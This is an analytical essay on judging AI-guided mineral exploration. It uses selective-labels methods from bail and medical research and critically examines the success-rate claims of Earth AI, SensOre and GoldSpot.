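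The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, so the outcomes of most of their cases are known. Kleinberg and colleagues started with those released defendants and let the model jail the riskiest until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. The next fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and their missed court dates were 9.9% lower. By jailing the same number of extra people, the model would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. The comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, because the model only jails people whom the lenient judges released and whose outcomes are on record.

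This approach could still mislead if the lenient judges were better at spotting dangerous defendants from information missing from the data, such as how a person behaved in court. The people they released would then be safer than they looked in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by using the lenient judges' cases to predict outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. The predictions were about right, so the lenient judges don't seem to have had this advantage.

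Contraction can't evaluate a model that recommends releasing people whom even lenient judges jailed. For that, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, the model could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. They then tried the harshest alternative, in which everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The model's cut fell to about 14%, which is 58% of the original gain. Adding this second result is much more persuasive than reporting the 24.7% alone, because it shows how wrong the assumption can be before the conclusion fails.

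### When a second company drills

In exploration, the equivalent of a lenient judge is a company that drills more of its targets. Suppose two companies have similar ground and 100 targets each. The eager one drills 40 and finds eight deposits, and the selective one drills 20 and finds five. A model then picks 20 of the eager company's 40 drilled targets. If those 20 include seven of the eight deposits, the model has improved on the selective company's choices, at least when it starts from a list that the eager company's geologists have already narrowed. This comparison requires no new drilling, but it doesn't show whether the eager company's 60 undrilled targets contain deposits.

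The requirement of "similar ground" is hard to meet. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for studies of this kind, requires that cases be assigned to decision-makers at random and that the choice of decision-maker affect the outcome only through the decision. Exploration usually violates the first condition because companies apply for the ground they like, often after reading the previous holder's reports. It usually violates the second because companies that make the same decision to test a target can carry it out differently, and one that drills to 50 meters may get a different answer from one that drills to 300.

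Companies also differ in more than their willingness to drill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example of judges who decide whether people were negligent. One finds 59% of people liable, including 20 careful people by mistake. Another finds only 51% liable, but that includes 180 careful people. A researcher who assumed the second judge was more lenient toward everyone would wrongly expect that judge to find fewer careful people liable. Similarly, a company that drills more holes than its rival may test fewer of the unfashionable targets, which are the ones where outcomes are missing.

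Still, ground does change hands. Greenvale Energy's *Elkedra Project* describes a 566-square-kilometer licence in the same district and lists 13 earlier rounds of exploration there since about 1970. In one of them, Earth AI produced model predictions but did no field work because of Covid. The others looked for phosphate, turquoise, diamonds, gold, tungsten, lithium and more. Greenvale, which is looking for uranium, says nobody had ever done field work on the uranium anomalies that a government aerial survey mapped in 1999.

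A later company's drilling therefore shows whether a model was right only if the company looks for the same metals, at least as deep. The company also has to choose its drill sites without relying on the model's low scores, because otherwise the advice will again determine which outcomes anyone sees. Waian and colleagues' report includes a map of the model's copper predictions for the abandoned blocks, so anyone who drills there for copper can compare the results with a forecast that Earth AI filed beforehand.

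Ground that companies drop for reasons unrelated to geology provides the fairest test. Near Elkedra, for example, one company failed to raise money for a rare earths search, and another left to concentrate on a clay project in South Australia. If a government drew lots between competing applicants for such ground, the allocation would be fairly close to the random assignment of cases to judges.

Exploration ground in the Northern Territory may change hands less often. Resources Review's *Northern Territory overhauls mining and extractives industries* describes a 2026 bill that removes the requirement to keep reducing a licence's area during its first term and extends the first renewal from two years to six. Companies will have more time to explore their ground properly, but less of it will pass to a second company that could check what the first one missed.

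### Drilling rejected targets at random

A company that doesn't want to wait for a successor can drill some low-ranked targets itself, choosing them by lottery. In the example with 100 targets, it could drill all of the top ten and a random nine of the other 90. Each low-ranked target then has a one in ten chance of a test, so each of the nine stands for ten. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting:

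estimated number of deposits = Σ (outcome ÷ probability of being tested)

The sum covers the targets the company drilled and counts a deposit as 1 and a barren hole as 0. If three of the top ten and one of the random nine succeed, the estimate is 3/1 + 1/0.1 = 13 deposits, of which the top ten held 23%. The formula would give the right number on average over many repetitions, but a single drilling program can be far off. The estimate would be three deposits if none of the nine succeeded and 23 if two did.

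The formula fails when some targets have no chance of being tested. The error doesn't show up as a division by zero, because those targets never enter the sum. A company that drills only its top ten gets 3/1 = 3, which implicitly counts the other 90 as barren. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) deals with this problem in a study of whether a different way of matching reviewers to papers would work better at two computer science venues. Some matches that the new method might make had been impossible under the old one. Weighting couldn't estimate the outcomes of those matches, so the researchers filled in assumed values or reported a range.

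It also matters that the company sets the odds of drilling each target itself, because analysts often have to estimate them afterward from the records. Say geologists drilled ten of the 90 low-ranked targets because they had noticed copper stains that weren't in the model's data, and found deposits at three. An analyst who didn't know about the stains would assume each target had a one in nine chance of being drilled and estimate 27 deposits among the 90. The model would look worthless, even though the true number might be five.

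The problem is harsher for doctors who treat patients after cardiac arrest. When they expect no recovery they may withdraw life support, and then nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines how this affects models that predict recovery. A follow-up, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), argues that the assumptions behind weighting are hard to justify here, since doctors act on unrecorded bedside observations and on the same judgments the model is meant to support. It instead scores the model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain, and for the rest compares the model with experts' guesses about what would have happened.

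De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-makers saw. They also turn to experts, and propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. In exploration, that would mean treating a place as barren if every geologist would reject it. This is reasonable where the right rocks are missing, but risky under thick sediment, where geologists may all reject a place only because they can't see what is there.

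### What thirty barren holes prove

When the odds are unknown or zero, the honest answer is a range. With no information about the 90 undrilled targets, they could hold anything from 0 to 90 deposits, so the company found between 3% and 100% of the total. Random holes narrow this, but slowly. If thirty random holes are all barren, the highest success rate p still consistent with that at 95% confidence solves

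(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 9.5%. For a company that has drilled ten of a thousand targets, this means that the other 990 could still hold 94 deposits.

Most explorers already expect a rate far below that in new ground, so they would learn almost nothing from thirty barren holes. Kreuzer and colleagues allowed $0.3 million for a first round of drilling. At that price, testing thirty random targets would cost $9 million, or more than 20 years of an average junior's early-stage spending. Random drilling makes sense mainly where success is fairly common, as in an established mining district. Elsewhere a company could randomize something cheaper, such as which low-ranked blocks get a proper soil survey. That would measure how often the model misses traces of metal at the surface, though it wouldn't reveal ore at depth.

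*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) works out how to weigh the losses from learning now against later benefits. In its simplest case, where all candidates look alike, the best policy is to accept freely at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. This suits a large company that will use the same model for decades. A junior company with money for ten holes has no later decisions to improve, so it would be paying for knowledge that mostly helps its competitors. Governments that already pay for regional surveys may be better placed to fund the random holes.

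### Empty ground and untested ground

Recording what people have already ruled out is much cheaper than drilling. In *Overcoming survival bias in targeting mineral deposits of the future*, Yousefi, Nykänen and colleagues (2024) distinguish two reasons for a blank on the map. It may reflect a negative test, where the data show with confidence that ore is unlikely even at depth, perhaps because erosion has removed the right rocks, or a null test, where the data can't exclude ore. They say explorers tend to assume that unfavorable ground is negative, and want exploration databases to record the two separately. Mapmakers make a similar assumption when they pick "barren" training cells at random. *GFM4MPM* (2024) found that many of these cells were in regions that geologists consider promising.

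By this standard, Earth AI's 35 readings are a null test wherever sediment covers the rock, and so are some much larger surveys. In the 1990s the mining company MIM collected 289 stream sediment samples on ground that overlaps Greenvale's licence and found extremely low metal values. MIM suspected that other material had diluted the samples, and in its summary Greenvale tells readers to disregard the results. A model given the results without that note would treat all 289 samples as evidence against exploring there.

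Yousefi and colleagues also looked for promising places that explorers had overlooked in a copper district in Iran. They mapped where faults cross the edges of intrusions (bodies of rock that rose as magma) and combined this with copper values from stream sediment. Their map placed the 22 known deposits within a smaller area than three conventional maps did, and it marked new targets. But those deposits had already been found, so the comparison can't show that the overlooked places hold ore. Yousefi and colleagues recommend further surveys there.

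A useful entry for an abandoned block would give the metals tested, the method, the depth reached and the reason for leaving. The reason matters because a lack of money and the absence of the host rock should have very different effects on the next explorer and the next model.

### Acting against advice

Even a company that can afford random tests may find that nobody wants to run them. A geologist who drills a low-ranked target and hits nothing can be blamed for wasting money against the model's advice, but no one gets blamed for a deposit that stays undiscovered. There is some evidence from bail decisions that following advice protects people from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases,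 which fits that explanation. Random tests are therefore more likely if management commits to them in advance and draws the targets itself, so that no geologist is blamed for a barren hole.

Drilling also affects the people who live and work on the land, because it needs tracks, water and access. The Elkedra licence lies on cattle stations and includes land under a native title determination (a ruling on Indigenous people's rights to land). People who agreed to a search for copper may not have agreed to holes where the company expects to find none, so the company should at least tell them which holes it chose at random.

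These costs are small beside those in the other fields. Releasing defendants at random would expose the public to crimes a judge could have prevented, and nobody would withdraw life support at random. So the bail researchers used existing differences between judges, and the cardiac arrest researchers settled for experts' guesses. Explorers have more freedom to randomize, since a barren hole mostly wastes money and a deposit one company overlooks will still be there for the next.

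## Earth AI's 75% success rate: what was counted

Earth AI, the company that gave up the 93 blocks in the Northern Territory, says its exploration succeeds 75% of the time, compared with an industry average of about 0.5%. That would make it 150 times as good at finding ore as its competitors only if the two figures measured the same thing. Earth AI has published several success rates since about 2020, and they differ mainly in what the company counted.

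### Sites, holes and projects

The earliest figure comes from an old web page, where Earth AI wrote that its technology could identify new greenfield anomalies (unusual readings that may point to ore) with a 26% success rate. The page gives no counts, but they are probably the ones in Not Boring's *Earth AI*, an essay by one of the company's investors. It describes how pairs of geologists drove into the desert around Alice Springs for six months to test 132 sites. They found 35 new prospects with mineralization at the surface, a rate of 26.5%. Earth AI's *Exploration funnel*, which sets out the company's criteria for each stage of its work, calls such a site a "metal prospect" and requires only unusual chemistry and minerals related to ore.

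The second figure counts drill holes. In October 2023 Earth AI announced that it had discovered molybdenum, a metal used in steel, at Willow Glen in New South Wales, and that it had raised the success rate from one in 200 to one in eight. Roman Teslyuk, the company's founder, said the eight were four earlier holes in the Northern Territory and four at Willow Glen. Success meant finding metal at a grade worth mining. Three samples contained 0.3%, 0.26% and 0.135% molybdenum, while two of the world's leading molybdenum mines work rock with 0.16% and 0.14%. The announcement doesn't give the thickness of the high-grade rock, and a thin vein may be worth nothing even at a high grade.

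One success in eight holes gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 53% for the true success rate. The lower end is the rate at which eight holes would produce at least one success 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which they would produce at most one success 2.5% of the time.

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.025 gives p = 0.3%

(1 − p)⁸ + 8p(1 − p)⁷ = 0.025 gives p = 53%

So the range just includes the industry rate of 0.5% that Earth AI said it had beaten. This calculation also assumes that the company fixed the number of holes in advance. If companies instead drill until their first success and then publish one divided by the number of holes as their success rate, the published rates will be too high on average. With a true rate of 0.5%, they would average 2.7%, because the few companies that succeed on their first or second hole would publish 100% or 50%.

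Four months later, Global Mining Review's *Earth AI announces maiden Ni-PGE-Cu discovery with Legacy Minerals using AI* gave a much higher figure, a 66% success rate "in identifying mineral prospects", after a second find, at Fontenoy in New South Wales. Two finds in three projects would explain that figure. Not Boring then counted a lead and silver find at Sandover in the Northern Territory as the third discovery in four attempts, or 75%. Drilling problems and COVID had interrupted the remaining project, which the company still hoped to prove.

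| Figure | Date | Unit | What counted as success | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | about 2020 | Site | New anomaly at the surface | Probably 35 of 132 |
| 1 in 8 | October 2023 | Drill hole | Metal at a grade worth mining | 1 of 8 |
| 66% | February 2024 | Probably project | "Mineral prospects" | Probably 2 of 3 |
| 75% | From 2024 | Project | "Discovery", not defined | 3 of 4 |

Earth AI doesn't appear to have published a definition or a count for the 75%, so the last row relies on its investor's account.

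Most of the jump from one in eight (12.5%) to 66% came from counting projects instead of holes. According to Not Boring, the Fontenoy find took 11 holes. Adding those to the first eight gives two finds in 19 holes, or 11%, slightly lower than the original 12.5%.

Counting either holes or projects can be reasonable. Someone who pays for whole projects wants to know how many succeed, and the holes in one project aren't independent tests, since geologists use each hole to place the next. But a company that chooses the unit after seeing the results can choose the one that gives the highest success rate. The Willow Glen find alone could be counted as one success in four holes at that site, one in eight holes overall, or one in two projects.

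A third choice would be to count the model's own targets, which would test the AI most directly. Earth AI drills a target only after its geologists have visited it and judged it promising. The 75% therefore describes only targets that had passed this field check, which roughly three quarters of sites failed in the desert survey.

### What the company has found

Earth AI's claim has real support. Teslyuk says that earlier explorers had gone over Willow Glen four times without finding a deposit. After the first discovery, the company drilled 500 meters and then a kilometer away and found more molybdenum, according to Not Boring. It also hired SRK, a mining consultancy, whose *Willow Glen porphyry targeting* describes a four-day field trip and recommends where to look for the richest rock. *Earth AI finds gold near Willow Glen molybdenum project* reports that later drilling found gold in seven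 samples at 1.14 grams per ton.

Earth AI's *Willow Glen* says, though, that others had found metals there before the AI was used. Explorers found gold, silver, copper and lead in surface rocks in the 1980s, and another company found copper in 2010. Rajive Ganguli, a mining engineer, says in the University of Utah's *Secret weapon in the race to mine more minerals* (2025) that many "AI discoveries" are in areas geologists already know.

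Fontenoy may be the bigger find. Earth AI (2024) describes palladium, platinum and nickel across two square kilometers, and suggests the site could be the world's largest prospect for platinum-group metals. The company took 80% of the project in exchange for A$4.5 million of development work, so it has backed this opinion with money. It later planned to drill up to 17 more holes there, according to Content Engine's *Massive Conductive Anomaly Identified at Earth AI's Largest Deposit*.

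The Sandover discovery didn't hold up when drilled. Earth AI's *Sandover* reports surface rocks with up to 24% lead and 469 grams of silver per ton, but the prospect was counted as the third success in four before Earth AI had drilled it. The company's first holes there were still to come in October 2024, according to The Market Online's *This car is made for drilling*. *Diamond Drilling Program for Pb-Ag Target* (2025), from Earth AI's Sandover partner Tivan, reports that three holes totaling 1,396 meters found no evidence of economic mineralization, "nor any indications approaching economic significance". The richest meter held 11 grams of silver per ton and 0.66% lead, compared with the 4% to 6% that Not Boring gives as the usual grade for a lead mine.

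If Sandover counts as a failure, the success rate falls to two in four, or 50%. But Earth AI was still citing 75% in August 2025, two months after Tivan's report, and New Atlas' *Startup harnesses the power of AI in the ongoing hunt for minerals* repeated the figure in 2026. The company may have added newer projects to the count, since it told reporters in 2025 that it had made three discoveries in the past 12 months, one of them indium, but outsiders can't check this without a list of its attempts.

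Any success rate Earth AI quoted in 2026 also excluded results from a lot of recent drilling. Teslyuk told New Atlas that the company was still waiting for results on 7,000 meters of samples because outside laboratories were taking months. Earth AI has opened its own laboratory to cut the wait from five months to five days, and says other firms will still check its finds.

The latest announcement came in November 2026. *Earth AI strikes copper and gold where explorers gave up*, a news item reposted on a forum by the user yesthatjallen, reports copper, gold and platinum along more than three kilometers of ground in New South Wales. Explorers first drilled there in 1969 and dismissed the ground as patchy. Teslyuk offers the find as an answer to skeptics who say AI finds only isolated rich samples. A continuous system of that length would be a good answer, but whether anyone can mine it depends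 on how thick and rich it is.

Teslyuk also says the model has marked 4,500 more targets. If 75% of those were discoveries, Earth AI would have about 3,400 discoveries waiting, as many as the whole industry would make in 75 years at its current rate. So the 75% can't be the success rate of the model's targets.

### Where the 0.5% comes from

Earth AI's 2024 announcement cites a two-page article that Bartrop and Guj published in 2009, *Estimating historical probabilities of discovery in mineral exploration*, for the industry average. Neither the announcement nor its footnote says what counted as an attempt or a discovery. In a study of one gold belt from the same year as the article, Guj and Fallon estimated a separate probability for each step from reconnaissance through drilling and resource estimate to mine. What counts as an attempt or a discovery greatly affects the success rate, because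 the chance of passing one step is much higher than the chance of passing them all.

A rate of 0.5% is at the top of the range that Kreuzer and colleagues give for greenfield exploration, and they define success as finding a future mine. If Bartrop and Guj's figure uses the same definition, Earth AI has compared two promising drilling results and some surface rocks with mines.

Other accounts credit the 0.5% to S&P Global. C3 Newsmag's *Can this Company Disrupt the Metals Market?* says that S&P found only 45 successes among 15,000 projects, but that is 0.3%. Not Boring gives fuller numbers for 2023, when 2,235 explorers drilled 53,582 holes across 15,515 projects and made about 45 discoveries. These figures can produce very different base rates:

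| Unit | Discoveries per unit |
| --- | --- |
| Drill hole | 0.08% |
| Project | 0.3% |
| Explorer | 2% |

The first row is the natural comparison for one in eight holes, but it is probably too favorable to Earth AI, making it look even better than its publicity did. The 45 discoveries had probably been explored much further than the metal in Earth AI's one successful hole. The industry's budget that year was $12.8 billion, or about $284 million per discovery. That is reasonably close to the $218 million Schodde calculates for a significant deposit, so the 45 are probably deposits whose rough size was known.

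The project rate covers only one year, while most projects last longer. If the average project ran for five years, about 1.5% would eventually produce a discovery. The number of projects also looks too high. S&P counted only 1,244 projects that reported drilling in 2025, so the 15,515 probably includes many that didn't drill. Dividing 45 discoveries by 1,244 gives 3.6%, about 12 times the published rate, although the two counts come from different years.

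An older study, *Probability of an Exploration Discovery in Canada* (Roscoe, 1971), measured success by money spent instead of by hole or project. It defined a "try" as $30,000 of exploration. The chance that one try would lead to a discovery fell from about 1% in 1951 to 0.1% in 1969. For 1969 to 1971, Roscoe estimated 0.096% (90% range: 0.042% to 0.153%), which works out to about $31 million per discovery.

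Earth AI does well by this measure. C3 Newsmag reports that the company's total funding reached $38 million after a $20 million round in January 2025, so Earth AI had raised about $18 million before then. That is about $9 million for each of its two drilled finds, excluding what its partners spent. Not Boring compares $2 million for Willow Glen with $218 million for the average discovery, which favors Earth AI more because only the industry average includes the cost of failures. Even $9 million per find is very cheap if the finds turn out to be significant deposits.

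### The same stage on both sides

The main weakness of the 75% is that "success" means something different in the 0.5% rate it is compared with. The small sample of four projects matters less. If each project really had a 0.5% chance of success, two or more successes in four would happen by luck only about once in 6,700 tries, so the company's record would be strong evidence of skill even without Sandover.

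| What counts as success | Earth AI | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promising drill results | 2 of 4 projects (50%) | 139 of 226 copper projects in 2025 (62%) |
| A deposit of significant size | None announced | About 45 of 15,515 projects in 2023 (0.3%) |
| A mine | None | 0.03% to 0.5% in greenfield exploration |

Earth AI's advantage disappears in the first row. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the company, because many of those copper projects were probably close to known deposits, where good results are easier to get. S&P's "significant results" may also be a lower standard than ore grade.

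New mines open 14 years after discovery on average, so the lower rows don't show that Earth AI has failed. The company's web pages list Willow Glen as "Hypothesis Testing" and Fontenoy as "Targeted Drilling", and at both stages it is too early to know whether the project will succeed.

Earlier discoveries provide a basis for a rough forecast. Schodde reviewed 3,500 significant discoveries from 1950 to 2013 and found that 45% had become mines, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *PDAC*. Multiplying Earth AI's originally claimed 75% by 45% gives 34%, and doing the same to the industry's 0.5% gives 0.2%. The ratio is still 150 because both rates are multiplied by the same factor. The 45% applies only to deposits already known to be significant, and Earth AI's finds have not yet been shown to be significant.

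Kreuzer and colleagues gave their copper-gold prospect a 30% chance of getting from an ore-grade hit to a big enough deposit. Borrowing that figure for Earth AI gives

50% × 30% × 45% ≈ 7%

This would still be an outstanding rate, about 14 times the top of the greenfield range. But two successes in four are consistent with a true rate as low as 7%, and starting from 7% instead of 50% gives a final figure of 0.9%, about twice the top of the range. The evidence so far is consistent with Earth AI being anywhere from slightly to vastly better than a good explorer.

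Not Boring, an investor in Earth AI, used a much lower number than 75% to value the company. It noted that only 21.6% of Australian discoveries in the past decade had succeeded, and multiplying 75% by that rate gives 16%. It then assumed one feasible mine in ten attempts, to allow for the possibility that Earth AI's early results were lucky. The 21.6% is lower than Schodde's 45% partly because many of the discoveries Schodde counted had decades longer to become mines.

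Earth AI's success rate would be far more informative if it used a definition the company already has. In its *Exploration funnel*, a project becomes a "located ore body" if, after three drill holes, the rock contains metals worth as much as a copper grade of 0.5%, the intercept is over 30 meters thick, and there is reasonable potential for more than 500 million tons within 500 meters of the surface. If the company published how many projects had entered this stage and how many had passed, outsiders could compare it with other explorers. In 2025, its finance chief, Monte Hackett, described the looser aim of drilling and proving that "there are chemical concentrations of metal there".

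### A Chilean test with a tonnage target

A success rate is easier to interpret when the criterion for success is stated, as it was in a test that engineers presented at the 2026 World Mining Congress. The test took place at an underground copper mine in Chile that used kriging, a standard way to estimate the grade of undrilled rock from nearby samples. The engineers trained a deep-learning model on the same mine and chose three targets where it predicted ore and kriging predicted waste. They counted a target as a success if drilling added at least 240 tons of copper to the mine's Measured resource, the category with the highest confidence.

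The drilling added 7,700 tons, about ten times the minimum of 720 tons needed for three successes. Every hole the engineers counted hit copper at more than three times the lowest grade worth mining. They also reported that each ton of copper cost 25% less to verify than in the mine's 2020–2021 drilling.

This is better evidence than a rate with no definition, because readers know what counted as success for each target. The three places were also well chosen, because kriging predicted waste at all of them. The results therefore show that kriging was wrong there and the new model was right.

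But the presentation doesn't say whether the engineers set the 240 tons before they drilled. Its count of holes is also inconsistent, with 12 completed in one sentence and "all 11" successful in the next. The total length of 2,200 meters is plausible for either number. If the twelfth hole missed, the hit rate drops only from 100% to 92%. If the engineers abandoned it or left it out for some other reason, readers should know why.

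The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. The targets were in a working copper mine and only had to be at least ten meters from known ore. Earlier drilling had already touched the edge of the ore at one target, and averaging over long samples had hidden high grades at another. Holes drilled at random places the same distance from known ore might also have hit copper quite often. The engineers also didn't drill where kriging predicted ore and the new model predicted waste, so the test couldn't reveal ore that the model would have missed. The lower cost is relative to earlier drilling in other parts of the mine, which may have been harder.

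The improvement seems to have come more from adding the geologists' descriptions of the core than from the type of model. In an earlier comparison on data from 2021 and 2022, the deep-learning model did about as well as kriging when it had only the metal assays to learn from. When it also used the descriptions, it identified 1.67 times as much ore at the same rate of false alarms.

### What companies have to disclose

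"Measured" is a term from the codes that govern what mining companies tell investors. The best known are the JORC Code in Australia and New Zealand and National Instrument 43-101 (NI 43-101) in Canada. Under both, a named expert with relevant experience must take responsibility for the technical information. To report a tonnage and grade as a resource, a company must show that the deposit has reasonable prospects of eventually being mined at a profit, and classify the estimate as Inferred, Indicated or Measured, in order of rising confidence.

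Under JORC, a company reporting drilling results must give the position, direction and depth of each important hole, and the length and grade of its intercepts, or explain why it left them out. It must also report low results along with high ones, so that a few rich samples don't mislead readers. NI 43-101 requires a full public technical report at certain points, such as when a company first announces a resource estimate.

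Neither code specifies how to calculate a success rate, but a reader with the grade and thickness for every hole could choose a definition and calculate the rate.

The Australian stock exchange requires the companies it lists to follow the JORC code, which also binds geologists who belong to the professional institutes behind it. NI 43-101 covers companies that issue securities and publish information about their mineral projects in Canada. Earth AI is private, so the Australian listing rules don't apply to it directly, but they apply to its listed partners, Tivan and Legacy Minerals.

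The Sandover result is public partly because Tivan, a listed company, had to tell its shareholders that the drilling had found nothing of economic significance. TipRanks' *Tivan Limited Concludes Aileron Drilling with No Significant Finds* summarizes the notice. The Northern Territory government had also paid part of the cost, and in return it required the report that gives the assays for all three holes. Earth AI owns Willow Glen outright, so no listed partner has to publish what the drilling finds there. Companies have to publish such results under stock exchange rules only while they are listed, and SensOre, another Australian company that used AI to look for ore, has already left the exchange.

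## SensOre and GoldSpot: how ventures that close or change course leave the record

SensOre's AI business left the Australian exchange in early 2024, but the listed company stayed under a new name, with different plans. GoldSpot Discoveries, a Canadian company that also used AI to pick drilling targets, split in a similar way in 2022. In both cases the old name went with the technology, and the stock exchange filings stayed with the listed company. Someone surveying AI exploration companies today could easily miss both and so judge the method only by the users who remain visible, an error called survivorship bias.

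### Eight projects and no resource

SensOre gathered maps, surveys and drilling records for much of Western Australia into one database and trained machine-learning models on it to predict deposits, at first mostly of gold. It raised A$7.5 million by selling shares at A$0.85 each and began trading on 11 February 2022. Its *Final Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) describes the drilling project by project, and its *Final Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) lists the licences it gave up, so outsiders can roughly count the projects it drilled and the licences it dropped.

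| Project | Drilling, November 2021 to July 2022 | Status by September 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balagundi | 89 holes | Given up |
| Tea Well | 74 holes | Given up |
| Maynards Dam and Marloo | 165 holes across the two | Both given up |
| Boodanoo | 35 holes | Kept |
| North Darlot | Number of holes not given | Kept |
| Mt Magnet North | 202 meters at depth | Kept |
| Moonera | One hole of 733 meters | Kept |

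SensOre therefore kept four of the eight projects it drilled, or 50%, but keeping a licence is a low standard. The filings report no resource estimate for any of the eight, and in the year to June 2023 the company wrote off A$4.0 million of exploration assets, more than half of what it had carried on its books a year earlier. It still held the four it had kept in March 2024. Two years later, after the company had been renamed Premier1 Lithium, the directors' review in its *Half-Year Financial Statements 2025* (2026) describes two gold projects, neither of them among the eight. The share of projects that advanced is 50% if counted in March 2024 and zero if counted in 2026.

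The 2023 report also shows how a single company's reporting can obscure its failures. Its review of exploration covers the projects SensOre kept and Desdemona North, which SensOre left because it couldn't agree with its partner on more time. The drilled projects it gave up appear only as licence numbers in a list, with no reason given.

Finding nothing in eight projects is still weak evidence against the method. Schodde (2014), in *Challenges and opportunities for under-cover exploration in Australia*, calculated that Australian explorers drilled about 530,000 meters for each discovery of at least moderate size. The lengths SensOre reported add up to about 17,600 meters, excluding North Darlot and the first eight holes at Balagundi. With that much drilling, an average explorer would have had about a 3% chance of a discovery, and one ten times better would still have found nothing about 70%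 of the time. The comparison is rough because the national total probably includes a lot of drilling around known deposits.

### Every result as a confirmation

SensOre and the trade press presented results that fell well short of a discovery as proof that the AI worked. At Boodanoo, the annual report of August 2022 said that the 35 holes had returned "no economically significant intercepts to date". The company then retested two of the holes in single-meter lengths, having first used four-meter lengths, according to *SensOre identifies new gold mineralisation in previously undrilled area*. The best single meter contained 1.19 grams of gold per ton. Three months after the annual report, the chief executive, Richard Taylor, called the same drilling a discovery and a "validation of SensOre's predictive approach".

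Testing shorter lengths raises the highest reading without adding any gold. If the other three meters were barren, the four-meter sample would have averaged only 0.3 grams. The result shows some gold where nobody had drilled before, which counts in the model's favor. But it was the best single meter from 1,143 meters of drilling, and it is unknown how often randomly placed holes in the same belt would do as well. Market Index's *SensOre's AI tech does it again with another gold detection* (2022) treated the result as proof of the technology. The publisher discloses that SensOre was a client.

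The best result at Balagundi was 34 meters at 0.54 grams per ton, and Taylor pointed to "elevated gold in all holes drilled", according to Market Index's *SensOre Updates on Balagundi Drilling and Other Recent Developments* (2022). After later drilling, Market Index's *SensOre hits evidence of gold on site WA Balagundi project target* reported gold exactly where the software had predicted it. But Balagundi is a historically mined goldfield 16 kilometers from one of Australia's largest gold mines, so a geologist without a model would also have expected some gold there. SensOre gave up the ground within about a year.

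The same thing happened with lithium. The company's models led it to Abbotts North, where surface rocks held up to 1.25% lithium oxide. Premier1 Lithium's *Half-Year Financial Statements 2023* (2024) says that this validated its machine learning. The first 11 holes found no more than 0.41%, according to *Premier1 Lithium confirms Abbotts North LCT pegmatite system* (LCT stands for lithium, caesium and tantalum). The company's announcement, *Results from First Drilling at Abbotts North Confirm LCT System* (2024), also uses "confirm" in its title, but its text reports that the search is moving to other targets nearby.

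In each case, the drilling could have counted against the model only if SensOre had said beforehand what result it expected. Earth AI's success rates had a similar weakness, because the definition of success changed from one figure to the next.

### Why SensOre changed course

In December 2023 SensOre decided to move its technology into a private company and use the listed one to look for lithium. SensOre's *Lithium Consolidation, Strongly Supported $3M Placement and Strategic Technology Demerger* (2023) attributes the decision to the stock market, where Australian investors hadn't matched the money available to technology companies in the United States. Shareholders approved the split in January 2024 and received shares in both companies.

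There is good evidence that SensOre was short of money. In May 2023 it was selling new shares at A$0.25, less than a third of the listing price, and its spending on exploration fell from A$5.0 million to A$2.0 million in a year. Some targets never got a fair test. SensOre abandoned its second hole at Moonera because of drilling conditions, and it surrendered Auralia, a nickel target, without reporting any drilling there, although the state had offered to pay up to A$150,000 of the cost. Funding can also fall across the whole industry. Schodde shows that annual exploration spending in Australia halved between June 2012 and December 2013, which must have stopped many projects regardless of how their owners chose targets.

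However, the lack of money and the lack of discoveries are linked. Investors might have paid more for the shares if the drilling had gone better. Mining Journal's *SensOre flips focus to lithium* attributes the change to "two years of limited success". The filings can't show how much each contributed.

Some clients remained interested in the technology. Outside revenue from exploration services rose from A$0.56 million to A$2.0 million in the year to June 2023, and the miner BHP extended its contract for nickel targets. Repeat business from a large miner is some evidence that the maps are useful. But clients mostly pay for maps long before anyone knows whether the targets contain ore, so sales can grow for years whether or not the method works.

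The renamed company has since gone back to exploring for gold. It chose its latest drilling targets from geological mapping, old chemical data and a drone magnetic survey, and the review doesn't mention AI. One of its two projects is Abbotts North, which it first chose for lithium. If it finds a gold deposit there, someone will probably credit the AI, although the model was used to search for lithium.

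### GoldSpot's better offer

GoldSpot's exit looks more like a success. The company started in 2016 and used algorithms to choose investments and to advise mining companies on where to drill. In January 2020 it announced that drilling on one of its targets in Newfoundland had hit 19 meters at 92.86 grams of gold per ton, according to Newsfile's *EarthLabs Inc*. Measured by length times grade, that interval held about 1,500 times as much gold as SensOre's best meter at Boodanoo.

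GoldSpot's shares began trading under the name EarthLabs in September 2022, as EarthLabs (2022) had announced. In December EarthLabs completed the sale of its consulting division to ALS, a large laboratory-testing company, which paid C$24 million in cash and took on up to C$6 million in liabilities. ALS's subsidiary is called ALS GoldSpot Discoveries, so the GoldSpot name passed to a company with a different owner. EarthLabs said it was selling because it expected to cut its research and administrative costs by about 70% and concentrate on software and data it could license to many customers.

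It would be wrong to count GoldSpot's sale to ALS as a failure. ALS (2022) describes GoldSpot as a global leader in AI, and companies don't usually pay C$24 million for a method they think has failed. But the price mainly reflects what ALS expected to earn from clients, and it also covered two other businesses, one that does field work and one that makes software for recording drill core. The sale announcements don't include the number of targets GoldSpot had recommended or how many of them clients had drilled.

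When EarthLabs sold the advice business, it kept royalties, or options to buy them, on 21 properties, including one owned by the company that drilled the Newfoundland hit. A royalty pays a small share of revenue if a mine opens, which gives EarthLabs a stake in some of the outcomes. A dated list of all 21 properties would let outsiders check in the 2030s how many became mines. The list would be a biased sample of GoldSpot's advice, though, since a company has little reason to collect royalties on ground it thinks is poor.

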